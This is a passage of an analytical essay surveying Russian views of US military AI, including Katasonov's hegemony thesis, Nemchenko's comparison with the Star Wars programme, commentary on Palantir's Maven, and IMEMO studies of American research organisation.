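On fondsk.ru, the explicit argument that the United States seeks hegemony through AI comes from another columnist, Valentin Katasonov. His article *Серьёзный удар по гегемонистским планам Вашингтона в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), or "A Serious Blow to Washington's Hegemonic Plans in Artificial Intelligence", discusses a UN meeting on governing AI, held in Geneva in July 2026 and attended by more than 160 countries. In his account, the United States opposes global rules because they could stop it from becoming the absolute leader in AI and using that lead to secure world hegemony. He argues that AI would thus support the weakening dollar, which he regards as the basis of American power since the Second World War. The "blow" is the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July, and he sees an alternative in states that accept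 international rules and pool their AI resources.

Katasonov's argument is more complete than anything Prokhvatilov has published on the subject under his own name. It includes an aim, a mechanism and a role for China, and it predicts that the United States will resist rules that would hold back its companies. American behaviour largely fits that prediction, but officials might also resist such rules because they think global rules would be slow and hard to enforce, or that China would break them. Katasonov would need evidence against those explanations. His theory is mainly about economic power, so even if it is right, it does not explain why the Pentagon built Maven.

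Alexander Nemchenko takes nearly the opposite view of the technology in *Искусственный интеллект или машинное обучение* ("Artificial Intelligence or Machine Learning", 2023). The paper carries the name of a research centre shared by MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, and the missile maker Almaz-Antey. He calls AI a media analogue of "Star Wars", the missile defence program that President Reagan announced in 1983, which he considers a geopolitical "bluff". The United States spent roughly $30 billion on the program over ten years and never built the shield Reagan had described. If AI is a similar bluff, Russia's worst mistake would be to ruin itself trying to keep up.

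The comparison with Reagan's missile shield fits the publicity better than the technology. The shield never stopped a missile in war, while Maven has tens of thousands of users and has helped to choose targets in Iran. DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which also began in 1983, is a closer precedent. It spent about $1 billion over a decade on projects including self-driving military vehicles and AI assistants for pilots. It fell well short of its goals, but researchers reached several of them decades later. A Russian analyst who dismissed the whole field as a bluff in 1990 would have been right for the next few years but badly wrong in the long run.

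Russian officials doubt American claims about military AI but want similar systems. In RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны оценили заявления американской Palantir о применении ИИ в боях* (24 November 2026), a defence ministry representative named Shcherbinin said that Palantir's and Anduril's claims about AI in combat contained a good deal of marketing. Seven weeks earlier, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, had predicted in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания российского аналога систем Palantir оценили* (2026) that Russia would create its own equivalent of Maven. Both can be right, since a product may be worth copying even if its maker exaggerates. But Maven will not give the United States lasting superiority if Russia can copy it.

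Russian academic studies tend to treat the American system as something to learn from. In *Система организации НИОКР в США на примере работ в области ИИ* (2022), Yaroslav Selyanin studies how the United States organises its AI research. He ranks American industry among the world leaders but notes that bad experiences with funding AI led to two "AI winters", when investors and governments largely lost interest. Lyudmila Pankova, Olga Gusarova and Dmitry Stefanovich study how the United States organises military research in general in *Система организации и управления военно-ориентированными НИОКР в США* (2023). All four worked at IMEMO, a Russian Academy of Sciences institute in Moscow for world politics and economics.

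In a 2025 article for *Russia in Global Affairs*, Stefanovich argues that rapid technical progress and worsening relations between states have made disruptive military technologies more important for achieving strategic aims, at a time when arms control has collapsed. This explanation applies to Russia and China as much as to the United States, and it doesn't require any of them to be seeking dominance.
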